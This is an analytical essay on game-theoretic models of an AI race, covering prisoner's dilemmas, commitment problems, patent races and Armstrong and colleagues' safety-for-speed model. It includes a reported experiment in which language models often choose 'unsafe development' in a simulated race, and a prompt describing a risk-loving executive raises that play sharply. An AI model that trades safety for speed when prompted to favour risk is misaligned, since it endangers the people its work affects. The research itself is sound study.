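Abraham and colleagues assume that both states see the same benefits and risks, but note that differing perceptions could change the results. If a state that believes in winner-take-all values the second prize at 20 and a sceptical state values it at 80, the believer faces the prisoner's dilemma in the table above and accelerates. By the sceptic's estimates, mutual restraint is worth 90 and accelerating alone is worth 84, so it would prefer that neither state raced. But if it expects the believer to accelerate, restraint is worth 76 and acceleration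 80, so it accelerates too.

The sceptic can be drawn into the race without changing its mind about the technology. It only has to think that its rival believes in a large prize, and that coming second is somewhat worse than coming first. In Mueller's account, China's leaders might not see second place as worse. They might prefer to let American companies get to AGI first and then exploit the results, expecting China to be better at using the technology. If second place were at least as good as first, the fear term would be zero or negative, and Washington's belief in a large prize would not draw Beijing into the race.

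Two sceptics can also race if each suspects the other of being a believer. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) model this situation for arms races in general. Each government knows its own inclination to arm but not its rival's. Almost all governments would prefer that neither side armed, but a very small fraction would arm whatever the other did.

That small fraction can set off a chain reaction. A few other governments are nervous enough to arm at even a tiny chance of facing an aggressive rival. Governments that realise this face a slightly larger chance that their rival will arm, which leads the next most nervous group to arm too, and so on. Under certain conditions, the only equilibrium is one in which every government arms, even though each thinks it extremely unlikely that the other is truly aggressive.

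The chain requires enough uncertainty about the size of the payoffs that another group is always close to changing its mind. Baliga and Sjöström contrast their result with a 1997 model by Andrew Kydd, which has two kinds of state, greedy ones and ones that want only security. If the greedy ones are rare enough, the others have no reason to arm, and no chain begins. Similarly, in RAND's model, a sceptic that requires only 40 per cent trust would not be worried by a 3 per cent chance that its rival is a believer.

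Baliga and Sjöström find that if committed racers are rare, talks can reduce the probability of an arms race from certainty to almost zero, even if nothing enforces what the two sides say. This is surprising because every government wants its rival to disarm and so has a motive to sound peaceful. In their solution, the most peaceful and the most aggressive governments both send a conciliatory message, while those in between send a hostile one. The governments in between know that a hostile message makes the rival more likely to arm, but they care most about knowing what the rival will do so they can match it.

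A friendly message therefore doesn't prove friendly intentions. Baliga and Sjöström cite the 1935 naval agreement, which limited the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British. Hitler signed it without intending to respect it. They also warn that talking does not help when both sides are known to prefer arming whatever the other does. So talks about AI look most useful while few leaders believe that the winner takes everything. If most come to believe it, talks alone will probably achieve little.

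One state may also be ahead. RAND's model gives the states equal chances when they make the same choice, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that a model of superintelligence has to distinguish between a frontrunner that may be able to pause from a position of strength and a laggard that is tempted to cut corners.

Suppose the frontrunner has a 70 per cent chance of winning when the two states make the same choice. Accelerating alone would raise its chance to 80 per cent, while the laggard's would rise from 30 to 50 per cent if it accelerated alone. If the prize gap is 80 and the danger is still 10, the frontrunner gains 8 from accelerating alone, which is less than the danger, and the laggard gains 16, which is more. The frontrunner would hold back if the laggard did, but the laggard will not, so the frontrunner accelerates to protect its lead.

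### If a second racer adds danger

Most of this section's conclusions about fear depend on RAND's assumption that one accelerating state creates the full danger. If each accelerating state instead adds 10 to the danger, the punishment payoff falls by 10. The temptation, reward and sucker's payoffs stay the same because they involve at most one racer. Fear then equals greed, since both are the racing gain minus 10.

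When B is 20, acceleration is still dominant, though fear has dropped from 16 to 6. When B is 60, a state facing an accelerating rival gets 62 from restraint and only 60 from accelerating. This is no longer an assurance game, because restraint is best whatever the rival does. The result about a single believer no longer holds either. The sceptic now expects 70 rather than 80 from racing a believer, and does better to hold back and get 76. The threshold for a small chance of total victory stays the same, because it depends only on T and R.

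How much danger a second racer adds depends on where the danger comes from. If each of two racers independently had a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the total chance of disaster would be 19 per cent, so the second would add almost as much danger as the first. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes that only the winner's AI matters, but its author acknowledges in a comment that a loser's AI might also cause a catastrophe. In that case, over much of the upper range of risk, restraint could be the best choice whatever the other side did. War and misuse, which RAND includes in c, also seem more likely with two reckless programmes than with one.

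If only the first AGI to arrive can cause a disaster, a second racer adds less danger, though still some. RAND's model subtracts the full c from both states' payoffs even when the careful state wins. If it subtracted c only when an accelerating state won, holding back would give a 30 per cent chance of avoiding the danger, and fear in the first example would fall from 16 to 13. This correction is much smaller, and the argument from fear still largely holds.

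*The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) presents a related result about military conflict. When each side would lose little from conflict and moving first brings a large advantage, aggression by one side encourages aggression by the other. Otherwise, each side tends to back off when it expects the other to be aggressive. In a race to advanced AI, a strong belief that the winner takes all pushes states towards racing when their rivals do, while they are pushed towards backing off if they strongly believe that two racers are much more dangerous than one.

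A government that held both beliefs could be in a game of Chicken. If the second racer added 20 in the example with B at 20, mutual acceleration would yield 30, less than the sucker's payoff of 34, while accelerating alone would still yield more than mutual restraint. Each state would then want to convince the other that it would race regardless.

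## Why a prize that ends the contest weakens reciprocity

In the game described so far, each state chooses only once. In practice, governments repeatedly decide how fast to develop AI, and each can respond to what the other has just done. In many contests this is enough to keep rivals cooperating, because a state that cheats can expect its rival to stop cooperating too. But that threat is much weaker if cheating might let a state win so completely that its rival can no longer respond.

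### The shadow of the future

Suppose states A and B play the game with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in every round. Both use grim trigger, a strategy of showing restraint until the other side accelerates and then accelerating permanently. If A cheats, it gets 4 instead of 3 in that round but 2 instead of 3 in every later one, so cheating leaves it worse off if it expects more than one further round.

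Tit-for-tat is a more forgiving strategy. A state starts with restraint and then copies its rival's move from the previous round, so the two sides can return to cooperation after a lapse. With these payoffs, tit-for-tat deters cheating under the same condition.

In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod called the effect of expected later rounds on present choices the "shadow of the future". The folk theorem, as Abraham and colleagues summarise it, holds that players who care enough about future rewards can sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma that has no known end. The theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation, because permanent mutual acceleration is also an equilibrium.

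If both sides know which round is the last, cooperation breaks down. In the final round, neither has any future cooperation to protect, so both accelerate. Both expect this, so they have no reason to hold back in the second-to-last round either, and so on back to the first round. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction.

### An opponent who cannot hit back

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, describes two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers living in peace to a gunfight. Expecting to be neighbours for a long time does not help them keep the peace, because tit-for-tat requires the victim to survive and retaliate.

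Suppose that in the repeated game, a state that accelerates alone has a 60 per cent chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage in that round, after which it gets 4 in every later round. If it fails, its rival retaliates and both get 2 in every later round. The cheat then averages 3.2 per later round, compared with 3 under mutual restraint. A longer future now makes cheating more attractive, so patient states have more reason to race than impatient ones.

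If the chance of a decisive advantage is below 50 per cent, the prospect of later rounds still encourages restraint, but less strongly. At 25 per cent, each later round is worth 2.5 to the cheat, and A has to expect more than two further rounds, rather than more than one, for restraint to be the better choice.

Fearon doubted that history offers many pure cases of the gunslingers' problem. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the advantage of striking first, yet they had lived at peace for years with the same military technology. He thought first-strike advantages more often made other disputes harder to settle. That record is less reassuring about advanced AI, because no state has yet had that capability.

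### RAND's repeated model

Abraham and colleagues build a repeated game in which AGI can arrive in any round. If it does not arrive, which happens with probability p, the states collect returns from their existing AI and play again. Each state earns C if both showed restraint, D if both accelerated, and F if it accelerated alone. If AGI arrives, the states receive the payoffs from RAND's one-shot model and the game ends.

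In the simpler version, each state picks restraint or acceleration at the start and keeps to it until AGI arrives. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium if

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

The second bracket is the greed term from the one-shot model, which was 6 when the second prize was 20. An average of p/(1 − p) rounds pass without AGI, so under the formula the extra interim returns from restraint, added up over those rounds, must exceed the greed term. If p is 0.9, there are nine such rounds on average and the extra return must exceed about 0.67 in each, but if p is 0.5, there is only one on average and the extra return must exceed 6.

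| Chance that AGI does not arrive in a round (p) | Average rounds without AGI | C − F must exceed, if B = 20 | C − F must exceed, if B = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.06 | −0.02 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.67 | −0.22 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 2 | −0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | −2 |

When B is 20, cooperation gets harder as the states come to think AGI is nearer, but when B is 60, it gets easier. The greed term is then −2 because the danger of accelerating outweighs the gain, and that danger counts for more the nearer AGI is. A negative number in the last column means that restraint can survive even if acceleration brings somewhat higher payoffs in the meantime. Short timelines therefore hurt cooperation in this model only if the prize gap is large enough to create a prisoner's dilemma.

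With B at 20, the condition also requires C to be larger than F, so restraint must bring better interim returns than accelerating alone. This could happen if hurried systems were unreliable and drove customers away. But a faster programme could just as easily earn more, and then restraint would fail at any value of p. Reciprocity has no effect here because neither state can respond to the other.

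In the second version, the states use grim trigger. Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation is stable if AGI is unlikely enough to arrive in any given round and mutual restraint brings better interim returns than mutual acceleration. As AGI becomes more likely, cooperation depends increasingly on the prize gap, how much accelerating alone raises a state's chance of winning, and the interim reward for doing so. Cooperation is easier to sustain when these are small.

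This calculation leaves out the interim returns to isolate the effect of the prize. With B at 20, a state that cheats expects 66 instead of 60 if AGI arrives in that round, a gain of 6. If AGI does not arrive, its rival starts accelerating too, and the cheating state expects 50, a loss of 10. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of arrival in that round is above 62.5 per cent. With a prize gap of 1,000, the figure for a decisive advantage in the earlier example, the threshold falls to 5 per cent.

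A round in this calculation is the time a state can accelerate before its rival responds, so the speed of detection is very important. Suppose AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving within a year. If the states take a year to discover cheating, grim trigger cannot sustain restraint with a gap of 1,000. If they discover it within three months, the chance that AGI arrives in a round is about 2.6 per cent, and grim trigger can sustain restraint.

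These figures are probably too hopeful. In RAND's model, a head start disappears as soon as the rival responds, and acceleration affects who gets AGI first but not when it arrives. A real crash programme would build a lead and might finish before anyone could respond. Fast detection may also be hard. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are so closely integrated that monitoring would have to reach into states' military and economic secrets.

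### Promises that a winner would not have to keep

Better inspection can show a state what its rival is doing now, but it cannot make the rival keep its promises after winning. The leading state might promise to share the benefits of AGI, respect the other state's sovereignty or let it catch up. Once the leader has a decisive strategic advantage, it has no outside reason to keep these promises, and the other state knows that in advance.

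Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Fearon uses it to explain why rational states sometimes fight even though war destroys things both sides want and they could usually find a settlement both prefer. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the same problem underlies several kinds of war. A state that is weak now but will soon be strong has to offer its rival enough to keep the peace. If its power will grow quickly and by a lot, both sides know it will want to break the deal, so the rival fights while it still has the advantage.

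Suppose A and B are evenly matched and war would destroy 10 per cent of whatever they are contesting. Each side can expect 45 per cent of the total if they fight now, so both would prefer to split it equally and peacefully. But if A's chance of winning a war is about to rise to 90 per cent, A could soon expect 81 per cent from fighting and would refuse to settle for less, leaving B with 19 per cent. Even if A gave B everything today, B would keep it only until the balance shifted, so B does better to attack now if it cares enough about the future.

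In Fearon's account, a declining state like B attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once A is stronger, not because it expects A to attack later. He gives the example of German and Austrian leaders before the First World War, who worried about Russia's growing military power. Russia could have promised not to press its interests in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have had good reason to press them anyway, so the promise would have done little to reassure them.

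In these models, trust breaks down even when each state understands the other's motives perfectly, because the rising state's future opportunities make its promise unreliable. Replacing a hostile leader with a friendlier one would help only if the new leader would pass up gains that the state could safely take.

Fearon and Powell assume that a state will use whatever bargaining power it has. A winner might hold back for the moral or political reasons Bostrom gives, but its rival's future would still depend on that restraint lasting.

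The models are about war, but the same reasoning also gives a state a reason to race. In the earlier example, second place was worth 60 if the winner left the loser alone and 20 if it did not. If the winner can break a promise to leave the loser alone without penalty, the loser has little reason to expect 60, so the promise does little to turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

Fearon describes one way out. A rising state can transfer some of the sources of its new strength to its rival, or limit them, so that the rival has less reason to attack. In the old European balance of power, states that gained territory sometimes allowed others to make compensating gains. An AI leader could similarly give its rival the means to keep up, though it would give up part of the lead it had raced for.

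### As the finish approaches

If these arguments are right, cooperation will weaken before anyone wins, once AGI looks close and both states expect the winner to gain a decisive advantage. The states then have less time to punish cheating, and promises about what happens after one of them wins lose value. The state that is behind also has more reason to interfere with the leader while it still can.

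A precise forecast could make cooperation collapse earlier still. RAND's model keeps p constant, so neither side can tell which round will be the last. Abraham and colleagues leave a changing p to future work. But suppose both governments knew that AGI would become too likely in 2030 for the threat of retaliation to work. They would expect a race from 2030 whatever happened in 2029, so they would have no reason to hold back in 2029 either, and the same reasoning would apply to each earlier year, back to the present. Uncertainty about the date, or good returns from restraint in the meantime, could prevent this.

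*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of war before one state develops it. The risk is lower when war would be more destructive. In Powell's simplest model, if war destroys 10 per cent of what is at stake, a patient state attacks when it expects its rival's chance of winning to rise by more than about 11 percentage points. If war destroys 30 per cent, the rise has to exceed 43 points, and if it destroys half or more, no rise is large enough to prompt an attack.

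A nuclear war would surely destroy more than half, so this model does not predict that a nuclear power will start one to stop a rival's AI project. Sabotage is a likelier response because it would destroy much less and its victim may not know whom to punish. In Root's model of the United States and China, a single round ends in mutual sabotage. Adding repeated play, powerful new weapons or the possibility of preemptive strikes makes competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds catastrophic risks that accumulate over time.

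The experts in the collection by Kreps and colleagues disagree about whether a faster race would be more dangerous. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which states are unsure of one another's capabilities, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage warns that speed leads to corner-cutting, and that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. Openness would reduce the miscalculations that worry Kreps, but it would not solve the commitment problem. In Powell's model, war can break out even when both sides know everything relevant, and fast changes in power are the most dangerous because they leave little time for concessions.

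### If AGI does not end the contest

Abraham and colleagues end their game when AGI arrives because they consider it "a one-time event". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also ends its game when one player deploys AGI, and the other's market share is expected to be close to zero. RAND's model gives the second state a positive payoff, which may be large, but no further moves, so that state still cannot punish the winner.

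Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a race that nobody can win outright. Two firms choose how fast to advance their AI while safety research progresses at a steady rate. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster, and only a disaster ends the game.

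Suppose the firms start level with safety research and can see each other's progress immediately. Under grim trigger, where each firm threatens to race forever if the other races, they can sustain a safe pace exactly when each earns at least as much from it as from mutual racing. This holds only if racing is not too dangerous, because otherwise the threat is not credible. A safe pace is harder to sustain if firms can hide new models before deploying them. If the risk is very low, the firms then cannot sustain it. At intermediate levels of risk, they can sustain it only if models stay hidden for a short enough time, and if the risk is high enough, they can sustain it however long models stay hidden.

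Fudenberg and Koh suggest their results might also apply to the United States and China. But a firm in their model always keeps some profit and can always resume development, whereas states that believe in a decisive strategic advantage fear losing the ability to respond. The model fits rivalry between states better if that fear is mistaken.

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that a state without AGI that could still destroy some of an attacker's cities would remain dangerous to invade and could resist coercion over its most vital interests. If he is right, a state that comes second can still harm the winner. If it also catches up technologically, the winner will need its cooperation again.

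Retaliation after AGI would then work much like a penalty in a treaty. With B at 20, accelerating alone is worth 6 more than mutual restraint. Suppose the loser might retaliate against a winner that had raced, reducing the winner's payoff by 20. A state that accelerates alone has a 70 per cent chance of winning, so the temptation disappears once the chance that the loser can and will retaliate exceeds about 43 per cent. The loser would have to find retaliation worthwhile, though, and a weaker state might prefer to trade with the winner. Catching up would also make second place better, which would shrink the prize gap.

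Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also think it is not obvious that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage. They add that a state worried about a rival gaining one has as much reason to seek an agreement as to race. An agreement could also keep the rival from gaining that advantage, but the state must believe that it will hold until the danger has passed.

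The arrival of AGI might not be that moment. If AGI would leave both states able to respond but superintelligence would not, they could cooperate through the first milestone and still face the gunslingers' problem at the second.

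## Models in which the winner takes all

Economists studied winner-take-all contests long before anyone applied the idea to AI. Their main example was the patent race, in which several firms work on the same invention and the first to finish gets the exclusive right to sell it. Models of AI races also have a single prize, but in them contestants can speed up by taking fewer safety precautions rather than by spending more money.

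### Patent races

In *Market Structure and Innovation*, Loury (1979) modeled identical firms that each decide once how much to spend on research. Spending more makes an early success more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The first firm to succeed gets the whole prize, and the others lose what they spent.

Suppose two firms compete for a prize of 100. Both discount future income at 4 per cent a year, and each unit of money a firm spends adds one percentage point to its yearly chance of success. If the firms could agree on their budgets, they would do best to spend 8 each, and the invention would take a little over six years on average. When they compete, each spends about 25 and the average wait falls to about two years. Each firm's expected profit falls from 32 to 21.

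These numbers are invented, but Loury proved in general that competing firms spend more than would be best for them jointly. When a firm spends more, part of its added chance of winning comes from its rivals, and it has no reason to count their loss. He also found that adding firms makes the invention arrive sooner, even though each firm then spends less, and that too many firms enter the race.

A pace of research that is too fast for the firms may still be good for everyone else, since the public may gain more from an invention than the winner can charge for it. In 1980 Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz compared a similar race with the choices of a planner who could set the number of laboratories and the effort of each. As Vickers reports in *Patent Races and Market Structure* (1985), each firm in their model did either the right amount of research or too little, depending on whether the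 firms considered their own effect on the race. The number of firms could be too high or too low.

Vickers objects that these are not really models of races, because a firm's past progress has no effect on its present chances. He and Christopher Harris addressed this in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987). In their main model, the leader works harder than the follower, and effort rises as the gap between them closes. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found much the same in a race with two stages. According to *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a follower should drop out unless it can hope to take the lead, even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's. Some laboratory evidence supports this picture. When Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, paired people in simulated patent races, average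 effort was highest among those who were tied.

If states behaved like these firms, a race would be most intense while they were level and would ease once one had a clear lead. But a firm that is behind in these patent-race models can only spend more, spend less or give up. A state that was behind in AI could also take safety risks that the leader would rather avoid.

### Trading safety for speed

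*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which contestants have that option. The paper appeared in a journal in 2016, and many later models of AI races build on it. The players are "teams", which could be companies or national projects. The model leaves out a government's other interests, so its results apply to states only as far as they behave like teams that want to finish first.

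Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. The team chooses its level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it does not, everyone suffers a disaster.

The maximum capability, μ, measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners on safety. When μ is 1, a team gains as much by dropping all its precautions as by going from the lowest possible capability to the highest. When μ is large, skimping on safety makes little difference to who wins.

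A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that a team with an enmity of 0.4 regards another's victory as "40% as bad as disaster".

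Despite the name, a team could have high enmity simply because it expects to get nothing if a rival wins. A government that believes the winner takes everything therefore has an e close to 1, whatever it feels about the other side.

### How a small lead becomes a large danger

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and let Δ be the strongest team's lead in capability over the second. To overtake, the second team must set its safety lower than the leader's by more than Δ. If the leader's safety is s, the second team can expect about s − Δ from just winning and (1 − e)s from letting the leader win. The leader is secure when these two amounts are equal, which happens at

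s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

At e = 1, the second team gets nothing from the leader's success, so it will accept almost any risk for a chance to win. A leader that is 0.2 ahead has to cut its safety to 0.2, where the second team cannot overtake it even with no precautions. The chance of disaster is then 80 per cent. At e = 0.4, the same leader can keep its safety at 0.5. The second team would have to cut its safety to 0.3 to draw level, and it would gain nothing by doing so because it already expects 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 if the leader wins.

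The strongest team wins in both cases, as it would have if everyone had taken full precautions. So the race does not change who gets AI first and only makes the winner's AI more dangerous.

To find the average chance of disaster with n teams, Armstrong and colleagues average over all the capabilities the teams might have. If μ is less than e, the answer is

1 − μ/(e(n + 1)).

If μ is at least e, the formula has an extra term, (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ), because safety cannot rise above 1, however long the lead. The formula without this term is easier to understand once we know that the average lead is μ/(n + 1). When μ is 1, the average lead is one-third for two teams but only one-sixth for five, because the top two teams in a larger group tend to be closer together.

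When enmity (e) is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five. When enmity is 0.4, it is 35 per cent with two teams and 60 per cent with five. Lowering enmity from 1 to 0.4 improves safety more here than reducing the number of teams from five to two.

Nobody knows the value of μ, so these percentages are not estimates of the real danger. If μ were 5 instead of 1, the chance of disaster for two teams with an enmity of 1 would be 19 per cent instead of 67.

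In the model, a team's interest in a safety agreement depends on whether it knows who is ahead. Before two teams with an enmity of 1 know their capabilities, each expects a payoff of about 0.17 from the race at μ = 1, and would expect 0.5 if both promised full safety, so both should want to sign. Once they know who is ahead, only the leader benefits from the promise, because the weaker team gets nothing either way. A government that knew it was behind and believed in winner-take-all in its purest form would therefore have nothing to lose from a dangerous race.

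### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues compare this case with two others. In one, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. In the other, no team knows even its own. This can happen when a team knows exactly how much money and talent it has but has no idea how hard it is to build advanced AI.

When no team knows any team's capability, even its own, all teams choose the same safety level, s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth es more than losing. But the cut also raises the risk of disaster by ε in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), capped at 1, which is full safety. When each team knows only its own capability, c, it chooses a safety level of c/(en − e + 1), also capped at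 1, so the least capable teams take the most risk.

The following table shows the average chance of disaster that the formulas give.

| Maximum capability, enmity and teams | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, e = 1, two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 2, e = 1, five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 1, e = 1, two teams | 50% | 67% | 67% |
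| μ = 1, e = 1, five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.4, two teams | 0% | 52% | 35% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.4, five teams | 50% | 68% | 60% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams do not know where they stand. Each team then has to allow for the possibility that it is already winning, in which case cutting corners would only endanger its own victory. The teams with the most to gain from taking risks lose this reason for caution once they know their position.

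Which kind of knowledge does the most harm depends on the other conditions. If each team knows only its own capability, the winner is reckless only when it is weak, and the strongest team is weak only if all the teams are. That quickly becomes unlikely as capability matters more. If every capability is public, the winner is reckless whenever the second team is close behind, which is much more common. At low enmity, however, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, as the last two rows show, because a leader that can see it is well ahead can take precautions and still win.

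This is compatible with the earlier argument that states need to detect cheating quickly to sustain restraint, because the two arguments concern different information. To punish a rival for cheating, a state needs to know how the rival is behaving, whereas the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model comes from knowing how capable the rival is. The teams in the model also choose only once, so they could not use information about each other's behaviour to reward restraint. In practice, an inspector who checked a laboratory's safety work would probably learn a good deal about its capabilities too. Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

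### When unsafe development spreads

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many steps, with a small benefit to share at each step and a large prize at the end. The model is evolutionary: players in a large population meet in pairs and tend to copy whoever is doing better. An unsafe player saves the cost of precautions and moves faster by a factor of s (here s stands for speed, not safety). A player who is unsafe throughout also has a probability p of a setback that wipes out their winnings.

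Some players are always safe, some are always unsafe, and the rest use tit-for-tat.

If the race is short, the final prize matters far more than anything the players earn on the way. Two unsafe players split the prize sooner than two safe ones, but each keeps its half with probability only 1 − p. Mutual safety yields higher winnings per round if p is above 1 − 1/s. But an unsafe player that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, so unsafe play spreads through the population unless p is above 1 − 1/(3s).

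When unsafe players are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. In the range between them, all players would do better if everyone were safe, but the population becomes unsafe anyway. Adding more contestants to each race widens this range, because a single unsafe player is enough to beat all the others.

Han and colleagues conclude that if the risk of disaster is below 33 per cent, unsafe development is better for everyone and regulation would do harm. They reach this conclusion by counting only what the racers win and lose, and by treating a disaster as a setback in which they lose their winnings. They find that the conclusion holds even if the racers share the setback, but it does not cover a catastrophe that killed people outside the race.

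In a long race, the income from each step outweighs the final prize, and the safe and tit-for-tat strategies take over unless both the risk and the chance of getting caught are low. Tit-for-tat players don't affect the outcome of a short race, because an unsafe opponent soon wins and leaves. Reciprocity has the same weakness in RAND's repeated game. In a long race, the threat to respond in kind lasts for thousands of rounds. Players can even be too cautious in a long race, passing up gains worth a small risk.

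Players act on how long they expect the race to last. Two governments that thought the decisive moment was two years away would behave as if the race were short, even if it turned out to last for decades. But the model describes an industry better than a rivalry between great powers, because strategies might spread by imitation among a hundred competing companies but do not between two states.

### People in the race game

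In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Domingos and Han turned a short version of this race into an experiment. They recruited people online, put them in pairs and asked each person to run a company. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After five rounds, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending in each further round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

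Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and players who tied split it. The winner, or both players after a tie, then risked losing everything they had earned to a setback. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

Because the leader takes the whole prize, a lead of half a step is worth as much as a huge one. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, a player that is unsafe once against an always-safe opponent can expect about 99, since it wins the full prize with only a 10 per cent risk of a setback. Each player gets 59 if both are always safe and about 7 if both are always unsafe.

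Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions: that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither. The failure of the first prediction also counts against the evolutionary model, because under its main settings almost everyone should have been unsafe at a risk of 60 per cent and safe at 90.

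After these results, the researchers looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. When players were level with their opponent and had just played safe, their odds of playing unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played unsafe.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen the safe option, each step a player was ahead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe choice. This result is only just statistically significant, and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out players' first moves. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, being further ahead was associated with slightly higher odds of another unsafe choice.

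In Domingos and Han's experiment, the prize always went to the leader, so the results don't show whether people would have acted more safely if the loser had received something too. An unsafe rival might beat you, but unlike in RAND's model, it could not cause a disaster that hurt you as well.

### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game, with each model playing both companies. They collected 60 sequences of moves from each model and compared them with sequences from 340 of the human players.

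Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to them, at 54 per cent. GPT-5-nano was the most cautious, at 17 per cent, followed by Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 and Claude Opus 5 at 33. The three Gemini models were between 73 and 83 per cent. For five of the models, Pham and colleagues also give the rate at each level of maximum risk over whole races:

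| Model | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models played more safely as the risk rose, while the two GPT models hardly changed their play. Claude Opus 5 changed the most, playing almost entirely unsafely at the lowest risk and almost entirely safely at the highest.

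Each model's play also varied much less than play across the human participants. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns, all of which occurred among the human players. Every sequence from Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two patterns. So a model can match the human average, as GPT-5.4-nano nearly did, without showing the variety found in a group of people.

A line in the prompt could affect how the models played more than the game itself did. When the researchers changed the description of the company's executive from very cautious to very fond of risk, unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models they tested. People's measured attitudes to risk had almost no connection with how they played.

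The models may not have understood what they were doing. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but correctly answered only 22 per cent of questions about how a move would change the state of the race. The seven models may be much better at this, but a plausible series of moves would not prove it.

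The researchers also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither model's rate rose steadily with each added player, although Armstrong and colleagues' formula for public capabilities suggests that danger should. However, the payoffs in each round also changed with the number of players, so this is not a clean test. The results depend so much on the model and the wording that simulated races between language models are very weak evidence of what governments would do.

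### One finish line and one winner

The models and experiments are about what happens if the first to finish wins the prize. They cannot show that advanced AI is such a contest, because their rules already include a finish line and a prize.

The assumption that the winner takes all has some basis in patent races, since the law defines what counts as winning and gives the winner an exclusive right. No law gives the first state to build superintelligence the sole right to have it. A rival can still build its own unless the winner can and will stop it. Even patents often fail to keep others out. *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (2012) cites evidence that their protection is imperfect, and so gives the loser a positive payoff too.

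Lower enmity has a similar effect in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Bova and colleagues' windfall clause, under which the winner gives away part of its profits, works by reducing enmity. The 67 per cent chance of disaster for two teams applies to the extreme case in which the loser gets nothing.

There may also be more than one race, since AGI will probably require solutions to several separate problems, as Han and colleagues point out. Vickers finds that in a series of patent races between two firms, one firm may pull further ahead with each invention, or the two may keep overtaking each other. Fierce competition in selling the product can lead to a single dominant firm, while milder competition can let the firm that is behind retake the lead. In such a series, the loser of one race can still reward or punish the winner in the next.

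The models of the AI race also treat safety as the only thing a contestant can trade for speed. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team cannot change its capability, and in the experiment, the rules make unsafe development 50 per cent faster. A real government could also speed up by buying more chips, hiring more researchers or stealing a rival's work. If these were better ways to gain speed than skimping on safety, a large prize might mainly lead to enormous spending, as it does in Loury's model.

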